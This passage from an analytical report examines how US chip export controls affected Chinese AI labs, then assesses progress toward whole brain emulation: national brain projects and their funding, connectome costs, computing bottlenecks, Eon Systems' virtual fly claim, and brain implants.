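If Moonshot's research slowed by half, it would fall another six months behind the frontier every year. On Gan's assumption about compute, a slowdown that large would mean losing three-quarters of its research chips. But doubling the time between releases doesn't necessarily halve progress, since each model could be a bigger advance. The figure is also a worst-case prediction, and a company that opposes a rule has a reason to emphasise the damage.

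Other evidence suggests that the controls made Chinese labs more efficient. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and worked around their slow connections by using part of each chip's processor to manage communication. It also did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision and designed the model to use only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. The communication workaround was a direct response to the restricted hardware. The other two methods would have saved money on any chip, and American labs also had good reason to look for similar savings.

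The controls also increased demand for Chinese chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. Huang wanted permission to sell more chips, but the Chinese government's behaviour supports part of his argument. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the government told large technology companies to stop buying one of the Nvidia chips they could still legally import. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that uses only domestic processors, is also a product of the shift to domestic chips.

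China would probably have tried to make its own AI chips even without the American export controls, since it set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before they began. Its production has been small. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Separate restrictions on chip-making tools help explain the low output, so the combined policy may encourage China to build a chip industry while slowing the industry's growth.

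China's shift to domestic chips can itself delay AI models. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed its next major model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. Such delays may be worthwhile for China if domestic chips eventually become good enough.

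American companies didn't slow down when export controls held Chinese labs back. Their spending on data centres grew enormously while the controls were in force. The controls may even have helped them, because when chips are scarce, those that China can't buy are available to others. But these chips can't always be sold elsewhere. In 2025 Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion, largely for H20 chips made for China that it could no longer sell.

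We can't tell what American companies would have done if China had faced no controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and the investment boom that followed would have outweighed any tendency to ease off. We also don't know how close Chinese labs would have come with unlimited chips. Their roughly constant lag could mean that the controls had little effect, or that they had a large effect that Chinese labs offset with efficient methods and copying.

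The effect of the November 2026 rule will be hard to isolate too. The rule came as American labs were trying to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, and in the same month that Anthropic postponed its next training run. Chinese labs could fall further behind in 2027 because they lost access to chips, to American models' answers, or to both. The gap could also narrow, either because Chinese labs found ways around the rule or because American labs slowed down.

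## Brain emulation: national projects, money and bottlenecks

Export controls can slow an AI lab down because AI research needs chips. They would matter much less to whole brain emulation, because its researchers mainly lack measurements from real brains. Several governments have launched large brain projects since 2013, but only the European one set out to simulate a whole human brain, so these projects are not in a race like the one among AI labs. The European project ended in 2023 without achieving that goal.

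### Recording, mapping and modelling

Researchers record brain activity in living animals using electrodes or proteins that glow when neurons are active. Electrodes can time each spike, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends, to the millisecond, but they usually record only hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Calcium imaging, the most common glowing-protein method, can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, but it often takes only one to 30 pictures a second, too slow to catch many individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded every neuron's spikes in any animal. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300.

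Researchers map a brain after the animal has died. They preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Complete connectomes exist for the worm and the fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the largest so far, a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system that Google and the Janelia research campus published in September 2026. In mice, the largest detailed map covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. A human sample of the same size is about 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

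A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs or how chemicals such as hormones change its behaviour. Modellers have to estimate these properties from recordings, and many estimates may fit the same recording. They can rule some out by switching particular neurons on or off and watching how the others react. They then test whether the model predicts activity they didn't use to build it, and whether it controls a simulated body as the animal would.

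### Four projects with different goals

The EU's Human Brain Project began in October 2013. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project expected €1 billion but received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation for the European Commission, counts all €607 million as EU funding.

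The United States announced its BRAIN Initiative in April 2013 to develop better tools for studying the brain. Japan's Brain/MINDS project started in 2014 and focuses on the marmoset, a small monkey. China launched its project in 2021 after years of planning. The project's main objective, according to Lu in *China Brain Project*, is to explore how the brain produces cognition in order to treat brain disorders and develop brain-inspired computing.

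| Project | Main aim | Money | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project (EU), 2013–2023 | A simulated human brain at first, later shared research tools | €607 million over ten years | Brain atlas, simulation software and a data platform, but no whole-brain simulation |
| BRAIN Initiative (US), since 2013 | Tools for recording, mapping and identifying brain cells | $2.4 billion in grants through 2021 | New tools, catalogues of cell types and support for the fly connectome |
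| Brain/MINDS (Japan), since 2014 | Maps of the marmoset brain and research on disease | About 3 billion yen ($27 million) in its first year | Marmoset brain atlases |
| China Brain Project, since 2021 | Cognition, brain disorders and brain-inspired computing | 5 billion yuan ($746 million) in its first five-year plan | 59 projects in its first phase |

The American and Chinese totals come from a *Science* article quoted in the University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club (September 21, 2022)*. Lu puts the budget for the first 59 Chinese projects at about 3.2 billion yuan.

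The Human Brain Project had the most ambitious goal but one of the smaller budgets. It received about €61 million a year, while the BRAIN Initiative awarded an average of about $300 million a year in its first eight years. The Human Brain Project's money also went to hundreds of scientists at 155 institutions, and much of it paid for work on robotics, medicine and new kinds of computer.

Poor management made things worse. In 2014, 18 laboratories left after Markram and two colleagues cut research on cognition, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The project replaced its leadership the next year and gradually turned to EBRAINS, an online platform for brain data and simulations. It also produced maps of about 200 brain regions and helped start a 356-patient trial of personalised brain models for epilepsy surgery. But its research remained fragmented. "I don't see the brain;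 I see bits of the brain," Yves Frégnac, a French scientist and member of the project, told Scientific American.

Better management wouldn't have supplied the data the Human Brain Project lacked. When the project started, the only animal with a complete connectome was the worm, and a human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons. The project's model of one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, has about 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections. Software generated those connections from microscope images, and nobody traced each one in a real brain. This fits Levin and Maas's argument that a crash programme can start before researchers know what to spend the money on.

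The national projects' money did more for emulation when it paid for measurement. The BRAIN Initiative helped fund the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, published in 2024. But much of the progress came from outside the national projects. Google and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private medical charity, paid for a large part of the work on fly connectomes.

It is hard to tell whether the national projects made measurement improve faster. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, says that the ability to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. The full report estimates that the number of neurons recorded, multiplied by the recording speed, has grown about 100-fold since 2008, or about 15-fold per decade. That looks like a large acceleration, but the two figures may not measure the same thing,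 and the 100-fold growth is counted from five years before the big projects began.

Going from recording a million neurons to recording all 70 million in a mouse would take 26 years at the older rate and 16 at the newer one. Both estimates could be too optimistic, because light and electrodes can reach only part of a living brain without damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will have to infer much of the activity in a mammal's brain from the brain's structure.

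### Did governments spend more because of each other?

National rivalry helped to justify the projects. Pipa and colleagues write that the EU programme behind the Human Brain Project aimed to turn Europe's scientific strength into a competitive advantage. When President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, he said he didn't want the next job-creating discoveries to happen in China, India or Germany. In the Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A*, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo says that China's government recognises brain science as a frontier where Chinese scientists should contribute substantially. But these statements are about competing in science and industry generally, not about a fear that another country will emulate a brain first.

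The timing is also weak evidence of a race. American scientists published the proposal that led to the BRAIN Initiative in June 2012, seven months before the EU chose to fund the Human Brain Project. They may have known that the European project was a candidate for funding, but they weren't responding to its selection. China launched its project more than eight years after the EU's choice.

Competition for grants may have influenced the European project more than competition between countries. The project was one of two winners of a very large EU award, and the neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary told Scientific American that it might not have received the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". The competition encouraged scientists to promise to simulate a whole brain, even though it didn't make the brain easier to measure.

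If rivalry kept budgets high, American funding should have held up after China started its project in 2021. Instead it rose briefly and then fell by more than half:

| Fiscal year | Base funding | 21st Century Cures Act funding | BRAIN Initiative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
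| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |
| 2027, if base funding stays flat | $234 million | None | $234 million |

The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains these changes. In 2016 Congress passed the Cures Act, which set extra payments for each year until 2026. The payment for 2023 was unusually large, so Congress cut the base funding that year, then left it low when the payments shrank. Congress had set the 2023 payment five years before the Chinese project began, so the 2023 peak was not a reaction to China.

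The budget partly recovered in 2026, as the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports, but most of the increase was another scheduled payment. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary of the 2027 spending bill confirms that the bill contains no direct Cures Act money. Without an increase in base funding, the initiative would have about a third of its 2023 budget.

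American agencies also awarded 37% fewer neuroscience grants in 2025 than in 2024, according to The Transmitter, partly because they began paying for several years of some grants upfront. That leaves money for fewer teams in any one year, even if the total budget stays the same.

Europe didn't keep spending to match China either. The Commission let the Human Brain Project end in 2023 and turned down an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, though it reopened the competition three months later. A computational neuroscientist who had worked on the project complained that everybody else was rushing and Europe had no time to "take a nap".

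China has meanwhile looked for partners. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* describes a 25-year effort with institutions in Australia, Germany, Hungary, India, South Korea and Spain. A country mainly trying to reach emulation first would have less reason to share this work. Rivalry may have helped start the brain projects, but it hasn't protected their budgets as one would expect in a race.

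### What a connectome would cost

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and at most a few thousand more work in neighbouring fields. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that worldwide funding for basic neuroscience averaged about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. Only a small part of that money went to emulation itself. Funding varied greatly over that period, and the BRAIN Initiative alone received more than the average in 2022 and 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, the four big American data-centre builders together spent $0.5 billion about every five hours.

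The summary sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. An updated overview, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives the neuron counts and brain volumes needed to see how cheap mapping would have to become:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Threshold for the whole map | $1 billion | $100 billion |
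| Threshold per neuron | $14 | $1.16 |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Brain volume, approximate | 440 cubic millimetres | 1.25 million cubic millimetres |
| Threshold per cubic millimetre | $2.3 million | $80,000 |

Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, compared with an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome of 1986. The cost has therefore halved about every 5.3 years. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will reach the mouse threshold in about 15 years and the human one in about 34. The summary's own chart shows the cost falling much faster, to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would require it to halve every nine months.

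The cost per neuron understates the remaining work, because neurons are much more spread out in mammals than in zebrafish. A young zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres. At $100 each, mapping them all costs $10 million, or $125 million per cubic millimetre. To reach the mouse threshold, the cost per neuron has to fall sevenfold, but the cost per cubic millimetre has to fall 55-fold. The required fall is probably somewhere in between, since the cost of imaging depends mostly on volume, while the cost of correcting the map depends more on the number and shape of the neurons.

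Even a perfect human connectome would complete only one of the three tasks. According to the summary, emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fly, could arrive within the decade and would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, less than the Human Brain Project spent. Such an effort could show which details of a brain a model must include. A human emulation would cost more than $10 billion and require cooperation among governments, charities and companies, which the summary puts about a decade or more away.

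Smaller investments continue. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes work by Davi Bock, whose lab took 21 million images for the fly connectome. He now wants to bring the lab's fast imaging to other areas of biology. The field has so few people that $19 million could make a noticeable difference, but it would cover less than 2% of the cost of a mouse connectome.

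### Why faster computers help less than they seem to

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when emulation might arrive by simulating 100,000 possible futures. In each, a project needs enough affordable computing power, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. It can succeed only when all three are ready, so

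arrival date = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

In the scenarios where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. A race to build faster supercomputers might therefore also speed up emulation.

However, faster hardware helps only until something else becomes the bottleneck. Suppose hardware would be ready in 2065, neuroscience in 2060 and scanning in 2050. Getting the hardware 20 years sooner would bring emulation forward by only five years.

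The 56% figure also depends heavily on how Sandberg projected computing prices. With older price data, hardware is last in only 32% of scenarios and neuroscience in 51%. With a simpler and slower projection, the median arrival date moves to 2115 and hardware is nearly always last. Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

In 2014, Sandberg assumed that an emulation project could spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, with each tenfold range equally likely, so half of his simulated projects spend less than about $32 million. AI companies now build data centres that cost many billions, and an emulation project could rent part of one.

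Computing power is also no longer the main hardware problem. The updated overview estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 10 exaflops and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. El Capitan already exceeds that speed on the mixed-precision test, although that test measures how fast it solves equations rather than simulates neurons. A mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory, which four to seven of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte Blackwell Ultra chips could provide. Moving data among the chips fast enough is harder than doing the arithmetic. The next supercomputer to lead the TOP500 ranking could help with this, but it wouldn't provide the new brain measurements that emulation also needs.

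These estimates assume fairly simple model neurons. Sandberg expected emulation to need more detail, which could require vastly more computing power, so hardware might become the bottleneck again. To find out how much detail, and therefore how much computing power, is necessary, researchers have to compare models with well-measured brains, probably those of small animals, and nobody has the data to do this yet.

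Rivalry could have a larger effect by getting serious scanning work started sooner. In Sandberg's model, this work begins within 30 years and then takes about a decade. If every starting year is equally likely, a race that started the work immediately would bring the scanning and neuroscience dates forward by 15 years on average. The date of emulation itself would move forward by less whenever hardware was the last requirement to be met. The model doesn't include how budgets affect the length of scanning work, so it can't show how much time extra money would save once the work begins.

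### The virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and began to eat. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and hoped to simulate a human one eventually.

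Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more careful account. Eon combined a published model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, and a published model of its body. Events in the virtual world, such as tasting sugar, activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and then software reads the activity of a few neurons that send signals to the body and turns it into commands such as "walk", "turn" or "groom". The body moves, the fly senses something new, and the cycle repeats.

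The brain model accounts for little of the behaviour in Eon's video. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the body already had trained controllers for walking and grooming. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord help turn commands into leg movements, and Eon didn't simulate any of them. A short program that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk could have produced a similar video. Eon acknowledges that the visual activity in the video has little effect on behaviour and the model leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

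Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who thinks a random network connected to the body in this way might also produce a walking fly. The experiment shows that a realistic walk isn't enough evidence of an emulation, so researchers should repeat such demonstrations with scrambled wiring. It doesn't prove that Eon's brain model is no better than a random one.

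Philip Shiu, who leads engineering at Eon and co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation Report, conceded that the fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, responded to the claim by calling for clear definitions and tests of success. Without them, companies can compete to be first to announce an emulation rather than to build a better one.

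Eon's announcement did make one group work faster. Brunton's team had started its worm project in December, but after the video appeared she hurried to include the results in a conference talk and wrote on the flight there. As with AI models, a competitor's announcement sped up the publication of work already under way. It did not bring Eon any closer to emulating a mouse, as it plans to do. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly and no complete connectome.

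### Brain implants are a different race

The United States and China are competing more openly over brain implants. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, first put its device in a patient in January 2024 and raised $650 million in June 2025. That year, seven Chinese government departments set goals of technical breakthroughs by 2027 and an internationally competitive industry by 2030. Patients need implants and companies can sell them, so rivalry over implants can attract money that emulation doesn't get.

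Brain implants help paralysed people control computers by picking up signals from a small area of the brain. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in a human brain. Software can learn which signals mean "move the cursor left" without data on how the neurons connect or what the rest of the brain is doing. Emulation needs both kinds of data, and current methods of mapping the connections require a dead brain.

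Brain implants and brain emulation share some technology. Better electrodes could improve recordings from animals, and human patients could provide data that researchers can't get any other way. But a company that wants to sell implants has good reason to make them safer and longer-lasting before it tries to record from millions more neurons, so progress in implants is a poor guide to the pace of emulation.

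### How the AI race affects emulation

AI already helps researchers map brains. The latest tracing software makes key errors at no more than a tenth of the earlier rate, which brings the cost of correcting a map down to about the cost of taking the images. If correction and imaging made up nearly all of the cost, software that eliminated the cost of correction would roughly halve the total. Getting from $100 to $14 per neuron would still require much cheaper imaging.

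AI can also make the data cheaper to store. The images of a human brain would fill 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, or 1 to 1.4 billion terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte, one copy would cost $20 billion to $28 billion. The best AI compression methods shrink brain images by a factor of up to 128. At that ratio, one copy would cost about $160 million to $220 million.

The AI race may also take people and money away from emulation. AI companies want the same experts in image analysis and large-scale computing, and they can pay much more. If they hired 50 of the people who now work directly on emulation, the field would lose at least a tenth of its staff. There is little evidence that this has happened on a large scale, and the cuts to the BRAIN Initiative had a different cause. But the prospect of advanced AI has attracted some people to emulation. Eon, for example, says it wants to help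 humans flourish in a world with superintelligence.

If AGI arrives within the next few years, as the AI Futures Project expects, it will almost certainly come before a human emulation and could do much of the remaining research. Less rivalry among AI labs would then delay emulation as well as AGI. A six-month delay to AGI might delay emulation by up to six months, minus any time saved because AI companies hired away fewer emulation researchers. Emulation wouldn't immediately follow AGI, because scanning tissue with microscopes and observing how living animals behave would still take time.

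Brain research could also speed up AI before it leads to an emulation. Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that work towards emulation might first produce AI that uses some of the brain's methods. Governments have funded brain research partly to advance AI. The American intelligence research agency IARPA funded the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in the hope of improving machine learning, and the Human Brain Project developed two computing systems modelled on neurons. CSET's *China AI Brain Research* found that some Chinese scientists think their brain research may eventually lead to AGI, but found no sign that a breakthrough was imminent.

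So far, AI has mostly helped brain mapping rather than the reverse. No leading AI model is known to depend on a connectome. But if researchers discovered how a small part of the brain learns so efficiently, an AI lab could test the idea on thousands of chips within weeks, while an emulation team would still have to map and record the rest of the brain. More competition over brain research could therefore bring AGI closer while leaving a human emulation decades away.
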